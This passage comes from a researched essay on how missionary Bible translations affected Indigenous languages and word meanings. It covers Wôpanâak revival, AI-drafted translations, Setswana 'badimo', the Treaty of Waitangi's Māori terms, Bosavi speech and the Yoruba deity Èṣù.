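The Wampanoag of south-eastern New England waited longer for a similar return. The first Bible printed in the Americas was in their language, Wôpanâak. John Eliot, minister of Roxbury near Boston, started learning it in the 1640s from Cockenoe, a Montaukett man whom English settlers had captured. James D. Smith III says in *Four historic paths* that the two began with the Ten Commandments and the Lord's Prayer. A missionary corporation in London funded the New Testament, published in 1661, and the whole Bible, published in 1663.

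The title page names only Eliot, but several Native men made the book possible. Job Nesutan and John Sassamon, who were fluent in both languages, helped translate it. James Printer, a Nipmuc whose own name was Wowaus, set type for it and later for the second edition of 1685. During that second printing, Eliot wrote that Printer was the only man available who could set and correct the pages with understanding.

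Converts lived in "praying towns", where many learned to read and write. For about a century Wampanoag people used the missionaries' alphabet for their own deeds, wills, petitions and letters, much as Maya scribes did in Yucatán. King Philip's War, which began in 1675, wrecked the towns. Sassamon's death, soon after he warned the governor of Plymouth of a coming attack, helped trigger the war. The colonists confined Christian Indians on islands in Boston Harbor, where many died, and both sides destroyed Bibles. Over the following generations, land loss, poverty and work among English speakers led to the language's decline. The last fluent speakers probably died in the second half of the nineteenth century.

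In 1993 Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Mashpee Wampanoag, helped start a project to bring back the Wôpanâak language. She had dreamed of people speaking words she did not understand, and came to believe the words were Wôpanâak. She studied linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Kenneth Hale, who had spent his career on Indigenous languages, and earned her master's degree in 2000.

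Eliot's Bible gave Baird a parallel text. Anybody can compare a verse in English with the same verse in Wôpanâak to work out what each word does, and the Bible is long enough to repeat most of the grammar many times. The deeds and letters showed everyday usage by people writing for their own purposes. Eliot's spelling left the pronunciation uncertain, so Baird and her colleagues compared the words with those in related Algonquian languages that people still spoke. They built new words for modern things from old roots. Their dictionary has more than 10,000 entries. Baird's daughter Mae Alice became the first native speaker in over a century. The project teaches Wampanoag families and opened an immersion school in 2016.

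This case supports only part of Sanneh's view. Wôpanâak had a Bible, a printing press and many literate speakers, and people still stopped speaking it. But Baird could not have rebuilt it in this way without the texts. The main early source for neighbouring Narragansett is a phrasebook that Roger Williams published in 1643, which gives Narragansett descendants far less material. The Wampanoag also regained the authority that Eliot had denied their translators on his title page, since they now decide what counts as good Wôpanâak and who may learn it.

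### Do written languages survive better?

Sanneh says that missions helped preserve African languages threatened by a more widely spoken one. Missionaries certainly recorded a great many. Smith (2018), in *Lamin Sanneh's Translating the Message*, repeats the book's estimate that Christian missions produced about 90% of the world's grammars and dictionaries of this kind. But recording a language does not ensure that people keep speaking it, as the Wampanoag found.

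Simply comparing languages that have a full Bible with those that don't would overstate the benefits of translation, because the languages with one have far more speakers on average. Evangelicals Now's *Technology boosts Bible translations to 800 mark* (2026) reports that an estimated 6.2 billion people can read Scripture in their own language, which in context seems to mean a full Bible. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, that is an average of nearly 8 million people for each of the 800 languages with a full Bible and about 320,000 for each of the others. A few very large languages, such as Mandarin, raise the first average, but the gap is enormous.

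Most of these languages were already large before the Bible was translated into them. Translators could reach more readers in a large language for the same work, and they needed a community whose children would still speak the language when the book was ready. Translators still select languages this way, as with those that Wycliffe leaves off its waiting list. Translated languages would therefore look healthier than untranslated ones even if translation did nothing for them.

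The best comparative data suggest the same thing. *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham and colleagues, 2022) tested 51 possible predictors across 6,511 languages. The number of first-language speakers mattered most. Languages were also more endangered in places with denser roads and, more surprisingly, with more years of schooling. The study was not designed to test the effect of a Bible, but the schooling result casts doubt on the idea that literacy in itself protects a small language, since people may learn to read at school in a bigger one.

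A proper test would match languages that had similar size, location and legal status before translation and follow them for about fifty years. Nobody seems to have done this, so the claim that a Bible keeps a language alive is plausible for some places but unproven in general.

The evidence for revival is better, even for recent translations. Australian governments forbade Nyoongar, the language of the area around Perth, in schools and homes, and a generation grew up without it. Eternity News' *A plan to rescue Nyoongar* reports that nobody attempted a Bible translation in it until the 1990s. John Harris, a consultant for Bible Society Australia, calls the Nyoongar translation of Luke a model for reviving a damaged language. He worked on the translation, so he is not a neutral judge, and the language is still at risk.

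### The 2009 debate on SIL

Many academic linguists relied on SIL's fonts, software and language catalogue, *Ethnologue*, but were uneasy about its religious purpose. In 2009 *Language*, the journal of the Linguistic Society of America, published a group of papers on the relationship between SIL and academic linguistics.

Patience Epps and Herb Ladley argued that SIL's missionary aim conflicts with its work for communities, because conversion changes the culture in which people use their language. When converts give up a song or ritual, its vocabulary is lost too, however good the new alphabet is. They wanted academic linguists to take more responsibility for helping speakers in practical ways.

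Kenneth Olson, an SIL linguist, defended SIL's language work as both a service motivated by its members' faith and serious linguistics in its own right. The defence has some force, since SIL teams have often written the only grammar of the language they worked on.

Courtney Handman, an anthropologist, pointed out that missionaries and secular linguists often believe that a people's own language carries its deepest identity, a belief the speakers may not share. Lise Dobrin and Jeff Good argued that universities reward theory and have left alphabets, primers and teacher training largely to SIL.

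I find it hard to see how either side could be right in general. SIL may serve a community well if it wants Christianity and a written language. In a divided community, an organisation that teaches literacy through the Gospels strengthens one party. A secular linguist who writes a grammar and goes home strengthens neither, but may leave nothing that speakers can use.

### AI drafts and the goal for 2033

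Bible agencies share Sanneh's optimism in their work with AI. Åkerman, Baines and colleagues (2023), a team led from SIL, write in *The eBible Corpus* that Bible translations have historically been "foundational" to standardising and revitalising languages. They collected 1,009 translations of Scripture in 833 languages and aligned them verse by verse. About a quarter of the translations are in languages spoken mainly in Papua New Guinea.

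The agencies mostly want first drafts. Translators complete a few books by hand, SIL's software fine-tunes a model on them, and the model drafts the next book for the translators to correct. The draft still has to go through the usual checks with speakers and a consultant. SIL has also developed tools that look for probable errors, such as a missing phrase. The drafting models are translation systems, not general-purpose LLMs.

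Åkerman and colleagues tested the method in the order real projects follow. They trained models on Mark, often the first book a team translates, and had them draft Matthew. Models trained on the Gospels and Acts drafted five short letters, and models trained on most of the New Testament drafted Romans and Revelation. The best results in their main comparison came from fine-tuning No Language Left Behind, a Meta model that already handled about 200 languages.

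The researchers scored the drafts with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the words and short phrases match an existing human translation. The headline results were 35.1 for an Austronesian language and 31.6 for a Trans-New Guinea one. Scores like these suggest that much of a draft is usable but much still needs correcting. The test also somewhat favored the models, because the researchers chose pairs of translations whose words lined up well. BLEU doesn't distinguish harmless errors from heretical ones or measure how many hours a translator saves.

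Measurements of how much time AI saves in Bible translation are hard to find. Evangelicals Now's *Translating the Bible with AI* says that AI could provide a Bible in a fraction of the time it took ten years ago, but gives no figures. The same publication's report on the 800th Bible credits computers, and generators to run them in remote areas. The United Bible Societies' count of full Bibles has lately risen by 26 a year, compared with an average of about 14 a year since 1998. Most of the recent Bibles were well under way before anyone could fine-tune a model to draft them, so AI can explain little of the increase so far.

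The agencies need the speed. The Christian linguist Randall Tan says that Wycliffe, SIL and others want 95% of all people to have a full Bible in their language by 2033. On the figures above, they would have to reach roughly two billion more people in seven years, after reaching 500 million since 2020. The goal is measured in people, not languages, which favours the larger languages still without a full Bible. Agencies could meet it and still leave thousands of small languages with a Gospel or nothing.

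Churches also have doubts about AI translation. Evangelicals Now asks where to draw the line, and lists human oversight and local communities among the issues. In a review of Sanneh that is not about AI, Yancy Smith, who directs translation services at Bible League International, argues that a translation becomes equivalent to the original when a community accepts it as such, and that comparing the texts cannot make it so. Producing a draft faster with AI does not make a community accept it sooner.

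Sanneh's argument raises a harder doubt about machine drafting. He rested it partly on Pentecost, when the disciples spoke and each listener heard his own language, and on trust that the Holy Spirit works through translation. Some Christians will extend that trust to a corrected machine draft and others will not. But his historical argument depends on missionaries having to keep asking speakers about their language. They asked for the name of God, and Barlow was still asking about ordinary Gikuyu words after forty years. A model that drafts Matthew from the choices made in Mark repeats the speakers' own words, including any they would have changed if asked again.

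## What happened to the meaning of words

Both sides in this dispute assume that a translator's choice of word can have a lasting effect on what speakers mean by it, but they disagree about who gained from the change. A new meaning in a printed Bible shows only what the translator wanted the word to mean. Historians also have to find out whether speakers adopted and kept the new meaning, and whether the older one disappeared.

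### What counts as proof

The best evidence of what a word used to mean would be a text that speakers wrote for one another before any missionary arrived. Yucatec Maya has such inscriptions, but most languages that missionaries first put into writing have no such texts. For Setswana, the language of the Batswana, the oldest records come from travellers and missionaries, who could misunderstand ordinary words. Moffat, who translated the Bible into Setswana, complained in 1842 that an interpreter had called the salvation of the soul "a very great sack" instead of a "great and important subject". The interpreter was right, as the Botswana biblical scholar Musa Dube explains in *The Bible in the Bush*. *Kgetsi* means a sack, but Batswana also use it for a weighty matter or a court case.

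Successive dictionaries can show a word gaining a new sense or losing an old one. But missionaries compiled most of the early ones, and a missionary might include a sense because his own Bible used it. His definitions also depended on whom he asked, as with the two Gikuyu dictionaries that gave different accounts of what a chief was. A new sense is therefore better evidence of actual usage when the compiler had no stake in the translation, and an old sense that survives in a missionary's dictionary is better evidence still.

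Speakers outside the churches are the hardest to find and probably the most useful for judging whether a word's everyday meaning has changed. Dobrin notes that wording from a translated Bible can become "church" language, which people recognise as prayerful. A word can have a special meaning in church for generations without changing its meaning elsewhere. English-speaking Catholics, for example, call the wafer at Mass "the host" and still use the same word for someone giving a party.

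### Ancestors as demons in the Setswana Bible

The *badimo*, or ancestors, watch over their descendants and speak for them to Modimo, the supreme divinity. The missionaries adopted the name Modimo for God. Families pour out beer or offer snuff to the *badimo*, and healers called *dingaka* consult them about illness and quarrels. Mothoagae (2024), in *The 1840 translation of the Gospel of Luke*, calls them the conscience of the people.

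In 1995 Dube was reading Matthew 15 with a group of Batswana women when she noticed that the Setswana Bible, a 1908 revision by the missionary Alfred Wookey, has the girl in the story possessed by *badimo*, the ancestors, where the English has a demon. She then looked up every New Testament passage in which Jesus casts out demons and found *badimo* each time. In Mark 5 a legion of them runs into a lake and drowns.

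Her study, *Consuming a Colonial Cultural Bomb* (1999), examined the first Setswana dictionaries as well as the Bible. She argues that the translators wanted to make Batswana feel a need for salvation by convincing them that what they held sacred was evil. Yoruba translators did something similar when they used the name of the deity Èṣù for the devil.

The wording Moffat printed does not clearly justify the blame he usually gets for the Setswana rendering. The Bible Society of South Africa's *The Bible* dates his Luke to 1830, his New Testament to 1840 and his complete Bible to 1857. Mothoagae compared the passages about demons in the two versions of Luke. The first uses the loanword *demona*, and the second uses another loanword, *bademoni*, which is "demon" with the Setswana prefix for a group of people.

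The 1840 text of 1 Corinthians 10, where Paul warns against sacrificing to devils, is more suspicious. It uses *Badimoni* three times and *bademoni* once. Mothoagae (2018) argues in *The reordering of the Batswana Cosmology in the 1840 English-Setswana New Testament* that Moffat deliberately built *Badimoni* from *badimo* to place the ancestors among the devils. But both spellings occur in a single verse, so *Badimoni* could also have come from inconsistent spelling or a printer's error. Whatever Moffat intended, a Motswana reader would probably have heard *badimo* in the word.

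The 1908 Bible goes further and uses *badimo* itself. Find.Bible's *Tswana Moffit Bible (TSNOLD)* lists two earlier revisions of Moffat's work, a corrected edition by Roger Price and John Brown in 1877 and a revision by John Mackenzie in 1890. Any of these men, or Wookey, could have made the change. Luke and 1 Corinthians are only two of the New Testament's 27 books, so Moffat may have written plain *badimo* elsewhere. But Dube says that Batswana had been reading this translation for more than 150 years, which is too long for Luke. The difference matters because a loanword that sounds like "ancestors" unfortunately hints that ancestors are demons, while the 1908 text states it outright.

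The first readers to respond in print wrote to *Mahoko a Becwana*, a newspaper that the London Missionary Society published at Kuruman, Moffat's old station, from 1883 to 1896. Many complained that Moffat's spelling did not match the way they spoke. Sebotseng Loatile told the editor in 1890 that "when we read our Bible we change the letters with our mouths". Dube treats this as resistance, in which readers trusted their own spoken Setswana over the printed page and could do the same with the word for ancestors. That is a reasonable guess, but the letters she quotes are about consonants. The letter writers were also reading Moffat's Bible or an early revision of it, and may never have seen the word for ancestors used to mean demons.

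An 1889 letter that Mothoagae reprints comes closer to the subject. Thelesho Magonaring asked why Christians had to treat the meat of cattle killed for initiation ceremonies as a sacrificial offering and refuse it, when they ate sorghum grown with a rainmaker's rain. He asked whether they drank guinea fowl soup and claimed not to eat the meat. He had accepted the missionaries' distinction between Christian and heathen but could not apply it. The letter is good evidence that mission teaching unsettled people's conduct, but it doesn't show what *badimo* meant to them.

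The women Dube met in the 1990s provide better evidence. They were leaders in African Independent Churches, which Africans founded outside the missions' control. They used the Bible as a divination set, the objects Batswana diviners throw to learn what the ancestors have to say about a problem, and they treated *badimo* and Jesus as powers on the same side. They had read the 1908 text, in which the ancestors drown in the lake, but it had not persuaded them that the ancestors were evil.

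It has not persuaded everyone trained in theology either. Mothoagae has a doctorate in New Testament studies, and in his 2024 book he thanks Modimo and Badimo together, in Setswana, for bringing it to completion. His glossary translates *badimo* simply as "ancestors". Yet translation.bible's *possessed by a demon*, a reference page for Bible translators, describes the 1908 version as still widely used, although the Bible Society published a new translation in 1970.

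So the main meaning of *badimo* survived. The Bible may instead have changed how some Christians felt about their ancestors. The translation could only do the harm Dube describes while *badimo* still meant ancestors, because if the word had come to mean only demons, readers would no longer have connected the verses with their own ancestors.

### Two words in the Treaty of Waitangi

New Zealanders are still arguing about a missionary's choice of words in a legal document. In 1839 the British government instructed Captain William Hobson to obtain a cession of sovereignty over some or all of the country from the *rangatira*, the Māori chiefs. According to the Waitangi Tribunal's *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti The Declaration and the Treaty* (2014), missionary societies were among those who had lobbied Britain to restrain its disorderly subjects there.

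Henry Williams, who led the Anglican mission, and his son Edward translated Hobson's treaty into Māori overnight on 4 February 1840. The first chiefs signed at Waitangi two days later. More than 500 eventually signed, all but about 40 of them on the Māori text, which differs from the English.

| | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | The chiefs cede to the Queen all the rights and powers of sovereignty. | The chiefs give the Queen all the *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, of their lands. |
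| Article 2 | The Queen guarantees them possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other property. If they want to sell land, the Crown has the first right to buy. | The Queen guarantees their *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chiefly authority, over their lands, villages and treasures. They give her the buying of any land they want to sell. |
| Article 3 | Māori receive the Queen's protection and the rights of British subjects. | Māori receive the Queen's protection and the same *tikanga*, meaning customs or rights, as the people of England. |

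Both disputed words had a history in missionary texts. *Kāwanatanga* was coined from *kāwana*, the missionaries' adaptation of "governor", and *-tanga*, which forms abstract nouns much as "-ship" does in English. In the Māori New Testament of 1837, Pontius Pilate was a *kāwana*. *Rangatiratanga* adds the same ending to *rangatira*, the ordinary Māori word for a chief, and in the Lord's Prayer it translated God's "kingdom".

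Northern chiefs had also seen both words in the Declaration of Independence they signed in 1835. The NZ Herald reports that the declaration's word for independence was *rangatiratanga*. Under the declaration, nobody could exercise *kāwanatanga* in the chiefs' territory unless the chiefs appointed them. A chief who knew these texts could reasonably conclude that article two let him keep the greater power and article one lent out a lesser one.

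The Bible doesn't settle the matter, though. Pilate answered to Caesar, but he could have a man crucified, so a reader of the Gospels had no reason to think a *kāwana* was harmless. Some northern Māori had also been to Sydney and seen a British governor at work. William Colenso, the mission's printer, wrote down the speeches that chiefs made the day before the signing. Te Kēmara, who signed the next day, said he might agree if he and the Governor were equals, but not if the Governor was to be high up and Te Kēmara low down.

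The Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, spent years on the question and heard evidence from about 70 people. Its *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) concluded that Britain meant to acquire the power to make and enforce law over everybody but never explained this to the chiefs. Hobson and his agents described "the power to control British subjects and thereby to protect Māori", according to the finding quoted in Scoop's *Report on Stage 1 of the Te Paparahi o Te Raki Inquiry*. They told the chiefs that they would keep their independence. The Tribunal thought that many chiefs signed only because they had been promised equality with the Governor, and that the limits of each side's authority would have to be negotiated wherever the two peoples lived together.

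The finding rests at least as much on what people said aloud as on the two nouns. Some scholars object that the chiefs did hand something over in article one, because the Māori text plainly gives the Queen government. They add that asking who held "sovereignty" imposes a European idea of absolute power on a text that doesn't contain it. The finding covers the signings in the Bay of Islands and Hokianga in February 1840 and did not change the Crown's position that it is sovereign today. As early as 1865, the politician James Edward FitzGerald asked Parliament whether Māori were bound by what they signed or by "what Captain Hobson meant them to sign".

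The missionaries' usage of both words lasted, and translation did not destroy the meaning of either. *Kāwanatanga* is now the ordinary Māori word for government and appears in the New Zealand Government's Māori name. *Rangatiratanga* still means God's kingdom in the Lord's Prayer, but outside church it has become the main word for Māori self-determination. The missionaries could not, however, control the conclusion that Māori readers drew from putting the two words side by side.

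### New ways of speaking in Bosavi

Bosavi, a rainforest area of Papua New Guinea, has a good record of how people talked before the missionaries came, unlike the Setswana and Māori cases. Bambi Schieffelin, an American linguistic anthropologist, first worked in Bosavi in the late 1960s, before evangelical missionaries settled there, and returned several times up to the 1990s. She had no part in the translation and could compare sermons with the everyday speech she had recorded.

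Words for European time were among the first things to change. *Marking Time* (Schieffelin 2000) describes new vocabulary for dividing up days, weeks, months and years, drawn from the local Kaluli language, English and Tok Pisin, the most widely shared language of Papua New Guinea. The words came with new schools, churches and labour schemes, which all expected people to turn up at set times and checked whether they had.

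People in Bosavi also used the new words to show which side they were on. Those who had joined the mission or worked with the government talked in European dates and hours, which set them apart from neighbours who did not. Schieffelin (2002), in *Marking Time*, calls this a "dichotomizing discourse", a way of talking that sorts people into two kinds. The Comaroffs' account of the Tswana and the mission clock describes the same thing, but Schieffelin's evidence is better because it comes from what people in Bosavi said.

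Bosavi people generally held that nobody can know what is in another person's mind, and they avoided saying what somebody else was thinking. The Gospels often report people's thoughts. In Mark 2, for example, the scribes object to Jesus silently, and he knows what they are thinking and answers them. Local pastors, who translated aloud from the Tok Pisin New Testament as they preached, had to find a way to say this in their own language. *Found in Translating* (Schieffelin 2007) examines changes of this kind in how people report speech and thought.

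Pastors had similar trouble with the word "parable". Tok Pisin translators first rendered it as *tok bokis*, "box talk", an expression for speech with a hidden meaning, and later changed it to *tok piksa*, "picture talk". A pastor who had learned to explain a parable as something concealed now had to explain it as an illustration. Missionaries caused this difficulty without changing any Kaluli words, because the pastors were translating from Tok Pisin.

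Schieffelin's *Christianizing Language and the Dis-placement of Culture in Bosavi, Papua New Guinea* (2014) describes missionaries who prized the local language and used it to preach against much of the life people had lived in it. Protestant missions also brought an ideal of sincerity. In Dobrin's account, prayer was supposed to come from the heart and match what the speaker believed, which gives listeners a reason to be interested in what others privately think.

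It is harder to judge how far these changes spread beyond Christians. Almost everyone had a use for the vocabulary of time, because people paid by the week needed names for the days. But a sermon about the scribes' secret thoughts gave people outside the church no reason to start guessing what their neighbours were thinking.

### Terms that speakers refused or remade

Speakers sometimes noticed that a word's meaning was changing and said so. In October 1883 Wookey, then editor of *Mahoko a Becwana*, attacked *bogadi*, the cattle that a Tswana husband's family gives to the wife's. He called it a shameful deed of darkness that amounted to buying a person, and argued that God had given Adam a wife without payment. Dube (2015), in *Translating Cultures*, remarks that Wookey overlooked Jacob, who worked fourteen years for his two wives.

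Fifteen letters followed over several years. Some writers agreed that *bogadi* was evil, though one conceded that every believer was involved in it. Others rejected the translation. Baruni Makutle wrote in 1884, "I don't know how *bogadi* changed into buying," and added that Batswana had learned from Europeans that a person could be bought. Joseph Molokwane challenged the editor to take a hundred cattle or more and try to buy a man's daughter, however poor her father was. Montshiwa, a chief, wrote that of all Tswana things, *bogadi* was the one that established a marriage.

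Wookey lost that argument, or at least never won it, but 25 years later his revision of the Bible presented ancestors as demons. Readers could answer him in a newspaper but not in the text of Matthew.

Missionaries working in isiZulu had to choose between several names for God, none of which quite fitted. Some in Natal used *uThixo*, which came from a Khoekhoe language and had become the name for God in the isiXhosa Bible, but it was foreign to Zulu speakers. John Colenso, the Anglican bishop of Natal, toured the colony in 1854 and asked people which names they used. He settled on *uNkulunkulu*, roughly "the very great one" or "the very old one", and *uMvelinqangi*, "the one who appeared first".

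Henry Callaway, another Anglican missionary, came to doubt Colenso's choice because of the long statements he collected from Zulu speakers for *The Religious System of the Amazulu*, published from 1868. Several described uNkulunkulu as the first man, who had come out of a bed of reeds and died long ago. A family might also call its own founding ancestor its *unkulunkulu*. People told Callaway that nobody worshipped the first man, because his descendants and the names for praising him had been lost.

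The missionaries went on disagreeing for years about the name for God. American missionaries published the first complete isiZulu Bible in 1883 and used *uNkulunkulu*, a word for a first ancestor. For most speakers the word now means God. *uMvelinqangi* survives beside it, including among people who honour their ancestors and do not go to church. In the next language group to the north and west, printed translations used the word for ancestors to mean demons, but people still used it for ancestors when they spoke.

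Modimo, the Setswana name for God, lies somewhere in between. Mothoagae, drawing on other Tswana scholars, argues that Modimo was neither male nor female. The noun does not belong to the grammatical class for people, and its traditional pronoun is closer to "it" than to "he". Moffat's translation of Luke made Modimo a father with a son. Mothoagae thinks this turned Modimo into a foreigner, but he also sees influence in the other direction, because a Motswana reader of Luke finds Modimo, with all that the name already implied, at work among the Jews. The converts Sanneh describes were pleased to draw much the same conclusion about their own names for God.

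### Why some meanings lasted

These half a dozen words are a small and biased sample. Scholars have written about *badimo* and *kāwanatanga* because people quarrelled over them. Words that changed without a quarrel left no published complaints, so there may be many lasting changes that nobody has studied. Even so, the cases suggest some conditions.

The most important factor was probably whether people outside church still did something that depended on the old meaning. Batswana went on making offerings to *badimo* and consulting them, so every funeral and illness reminded them who the ancestors were. *Bogadi* kept its meaning in the same way because people went on getting married. Nobody prayed to uNkulunkulu or made offerings to him, so his name was available for a new meaning. If this is right, a mission that suppressed a ceremony did more to change the vocabulary than one that only mistranslated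 the word for it. New words such as *kāwana* had no old meaning for such practices to preserve.

Law could support either side in a dispute over meaning. Under Tswana custom, a couple without *bogadi* (bridewealth) were not married, which caused serious trouble when one of them died, and an editor's opinion could not change that. In New Zealand, the Treaty of Waitangi Act of 1975 has kept a disagreement open. It set up the Waitangi Tribunal and required it to consider both the Māori and English texts, so no court or government can treat the English meaning of article one as the only one.

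Printed translations changed the meanings of words less than the theory of lost control would suggest. Wookey's translation has used *badimo* to mean demons for 118 years, but the word has not taken on that meaning in ordinary speech. Print seems to have had more effect when it settled a choice between rival terms. The 1883 Bible did this for the name of God in isiZulu, because a church that wanted a complete Bible had to accept the name it used.

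Schooling also spread outsiders' ways of using language, but it helped some people challenge them. In Yucatán the scribes wrote as the missions had taught them, and in Bosavi school was one of the places where people learned to talk about time in weeks and hours. But most of the Batswana who wrote to *Mahoko a Becwana* had been to mission schools, and they used what they had learned there to argue that the missionaries were wrong about Setswana.

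Competition between churches delayed agreement on a term, which gave speakers more say. While the missions in Natal disagreed, Colenso and Callaway had to keep asking Zulu speakers what the words meant. The London Missionary Society had less reason to ask. Its missionaries met at Kuruman in 1889 and voted to keep most of Moffat's spelling, against the wishes of the readers who had written in. A century later, the Society's wording was still in the Bible used by the women Dube studied. But these women belonged to their own churches, where no missionary could correct the way they read it.

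## One word followed from the Yoruba Bible to Google Translate

The Setswana Bible used the word for ancestors to mean demons, but Batswana went on honouring their ancestors under the same name. A similar choice had a much greater effect in Yoruba, a language of south-western Nigeria and neighbouring countries. Yoruba Christians commonly use Èṣù, the name of a Yoruba god, to mean the devil, and in 2015 Google Translate was translating both "devil" and "Satan" as Èṣù. A missionary's vocabulary shows when this usage began, and a linguist who worked at Google has described how the company's translation changed.

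### Who Èṣù is

Èṣù is one of the *òrìṣà*, the deities who rank below the supreme being, Olódùmarè or Ọlọ́run. He carries messages between gods and people. Igboin, in *Olódumare and Esu in Yorubá Religious Thought*, calls him the "inspector general of rituals", who reports to Olódùmarè on whether people have made their sacrifices properly. Nickel (2015), in *Linguistic power in mid-19th century correspondence from the Church Missionary Society*, writes that worshippers sought his protection but also dreaded him, because he punished people who neglected a sacrifice and might spoil anyone's offering.

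Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún, a Nigerian linguist, retells a famous story about Èṣù on the YorubaName blog. Èṣù wears clothes that are red on one side and black on the other and walks between two close friends. Each friend sees only one colour, and their argument about it ends the friendship. The story fits well with *Èṣù and ethics in the Yorùbá world view* (2020), which presents Èṣù as a god who demands careful attention to the facts before anybody passes judgement.

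None of this makes Èṣù God's enemy. Bolaji Idowu, a Methodist minister who wrote a standard book on Yoruba religion, held that Èṣù could not be the devil of the New Testament, who is wholly evil. Idowu thought the nearest biblical figure was the Satan of the Book of Job, who appears among God's servants and needs God's permission to test Job. Adebowale (2016), in *The Devil*, prefers to compare Èṣù with Hermes, the Greek gods' herald and trickster.

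Yoruba people already feared Èṣù, and Christian translators exaggerated that fear. Túbọ̀sún discusses a saying that asks Èṣù to leave the speaker alone and trouble somebody else's child. Some of Èṣù's defenders make him too benign. Danoye Oguntola-Laguda, a Nigerian scholar of religion, argues that Èṣù does more good than harm and that people blame him for their own faults. Igboin answers that in Yoruba belief many evils do trace back to Èṣù.

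### Dating the equation

Samuel Ajayi Crowther, who led the Yoruba translation, was a boy when slave raiders kidnapped him from the town of Osogun in 1821. British forces intercepted the slave ship carrying him, and he later worked in Sierra Leone for the Church Missionary Society (CMS), an Anglican mission based in London.

Press accounts often date Crowther's use of Èṣù for Satan too late. Global Voices' *The Yoruba campaign to correct a 140-year-old localization error* says the mission commissioned him to translate the Bible in 1860, and counts its 140 years from the publication of the complete Yoruba Bible. But Crowther's *Vocabulary of the Yoruba Language*, which the library catalogue of SOAS University of London dates to 1843, already defines Èṣù as "Satan, demon, adversary, fiend". It defines Ẹlẹ́gbára, another name for Èṣù, as "God of mischief, Satan". Crowther also began translating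 Luke and Acts in 1843, for services in Sierra Leone. Both definitions were therefore in print before the CMS opened its mission in Yoruba country in 1845.

Nickel found the same usage in the mission's later papers. A collection of 15 short Yoruba hymns from 1857 mentioned Èṣù eight times as the devil. That year Thomas King, a Yoruba missionary who helped translate the Bible, described a statue of Èṣù as "a muddy demon of the most disgusting shape". Many statues in the area had an erect penis, which may explain his disgust.

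Christians had made a similar connection a century before Crowther. In 1731 António da Costa Peixoto compiled a glossary to help the Portuguese in Brazil talk to enslaved Africans who spoke Gbe, a group of languages from the coast west of the Yoruba. Nunes reports in *Slaves' mobility in Brazil in the 18th century* that the glossary links the devil with Legbá, the Gbe counterpart of Èṣù, and attributes this to Legbá's deceit, sexual imagery and popularity. Peixoto's work remained in manuscript until 1944, so Crowther almost certainly never read it. The two men probably reached the same conclusion separately, or drew on a common view among Christians on that coast.

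The glossary also counts against the theory that Crowther acted out of spite, because Peixoto made nearly the same connection with no such motive. The journalist Remi Oyeyemi argued that Crowther had slandered Èṣù to punish the Yoruba for selling him into slavery. A column in the Nigerian newspaper ThisDay (2022) called the rendering wrong but innocent.

Crowther and his colleagues had other words for the devil besides Èṣù. In the Yoruba Lord's Prayer, "deliver us from evil" asks for rescue from *bìlísì*, a loanword from Iblis, the Arabic name for the devil, which had reached Yoruba from the Muslim north. They also used *Sàtánì*, a loanword from the Bible. Turton (2012), in *Esu Is Satan Re*, says that most of the Yoruba Bible has *Sàtánì*, while *Understanding the Bible in the Nigerian Context* calls Èṣù the constant choice for Satan in successive Yoruba translations. The most likely explanation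 for this disagreement is that the translators usually followed the English Bible's two words, using Èṣù for "devil" and *Sàtánì* for "Satan". But readers had little reason to distinguish them, since both words meant the same enemy.

### A Yoruba speaker in an English mission

Crowther was an outside translator in terms of authority, because the CMS employed him and its London committee had instructed him to start preaching in Yoruba. Charles Gollmer, a German colleague who began learning Yoruba only in early 1844, edited his first drafts and added notes on their language and theology. Another committee reviewed the spelling and edited passages before printing. Nickel counts only a handful of people involved, when there were perhaps two million Yoruba.

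Although London could have rejected the word, a Yoruba convert probably chose it. The 1843 definition appeared under Crowther's name, and nobody seems to have shown that a European suggested it. Crowther and King had both lived among Èṣù's worshippers as children, so, unlike Moffat struggling with Setswana, they are unlikely to have simply misunderstood an unfamiliar religion. They had become Christians and judged their former gods accordingly. Critics of outside translators usually assume that the outsider is also a foreigner, which is probably not true here.

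Other converts then gave Èṣù a larger role than the European missionaries wanted. The missionaries' Protestant tradition increasingly treated evil as something abstract within a person, while many Yoruba Christians thought of the devil as a powerful enemy outside them. In 1872 Akibode, a former diviner, prayed about a strong man who had tied him up and thrown him into a pit. Akibode said he had managed to send his children to God but could not escape himself. The prayer survives only in a missionary's English, so it is uncertain what he called the strong man. The image comes partly from Mark's Gospel and partly, it seems, from the slave raids of his own time.

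Nickel says in *Spreading which word* that the reinterpretation of Èṣù "backfired" on the missionaries because it let converts keep part of their old religion. They no longer made offerings to Èṣù, but they still believed in him and organised much of their faith around defeating him. This partly supports Sanneh's view that translation took control of the message away from missionaries. The translation did much less for people who kept worshipping Èṣù.

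### Names, schools and a public argument

The new meaning spread far beyond the Bible. A blog post about *A Dictionary of the Yoruba Language* (2012) reports that a 1962 impression of this Oxford University Press dictionary defined Èṣù as "devil; bad influence". A personal blog is a weak source, but the definition is plausible given Crowther's earlier one. By then, many Yoruba people also used the word in roughly that sense.

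Túbọ̀sún gives better evidence from personal names. Families who honoured the god had names such as Èṣùbíyìí, "Èṣù gave birth to this". Classmates from Christian homes, who knew Èṣù only from church, bullied children with these names, and Pentecostal churches added to the pressure. Some families replaced the god's name with *Olú*, a title for a lord, and became Olúbíyìí. A person who stayed away from church might hear the insult *ọmọ Èṣù*, "child of the devil", which sounded like the opposite of *ọmọ Jésù*, "child of Jesus". Túbọ̀sún gives no figures, but a historian could at least count the name changes in school registers.

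Unlike the Batswana who kept up their offerings to the ancestors, many Yoruba converts had given up the sacrifices that kept Èṣù's older role familiar. Their children heard his name mainly in church. But people still worship Èṣù. OkayAfrica's *Esu is Not the Devil* describes a small white shrine to him at Ojuelegba, one of the busiest junctions in Lagos.

Worshippers say the translation has done them serious harm. Akanbi Ifadola Afofun, a priest of Ifá, the Yoruba system of divination, comes from a family devoted to Èṣù. He told Global Voices that the confusion of Èṣù with Satan had damaged his relationship with the god when he was growing up. At a march in 2023, Fayemi Fakayode, a leader of traditional worshippers in Oyo State, blamed the translation for discrimination and even killing, according to Nigerian Tribune's *How Ajayi Crowther committed error while translating English bible to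 Yoruba*.

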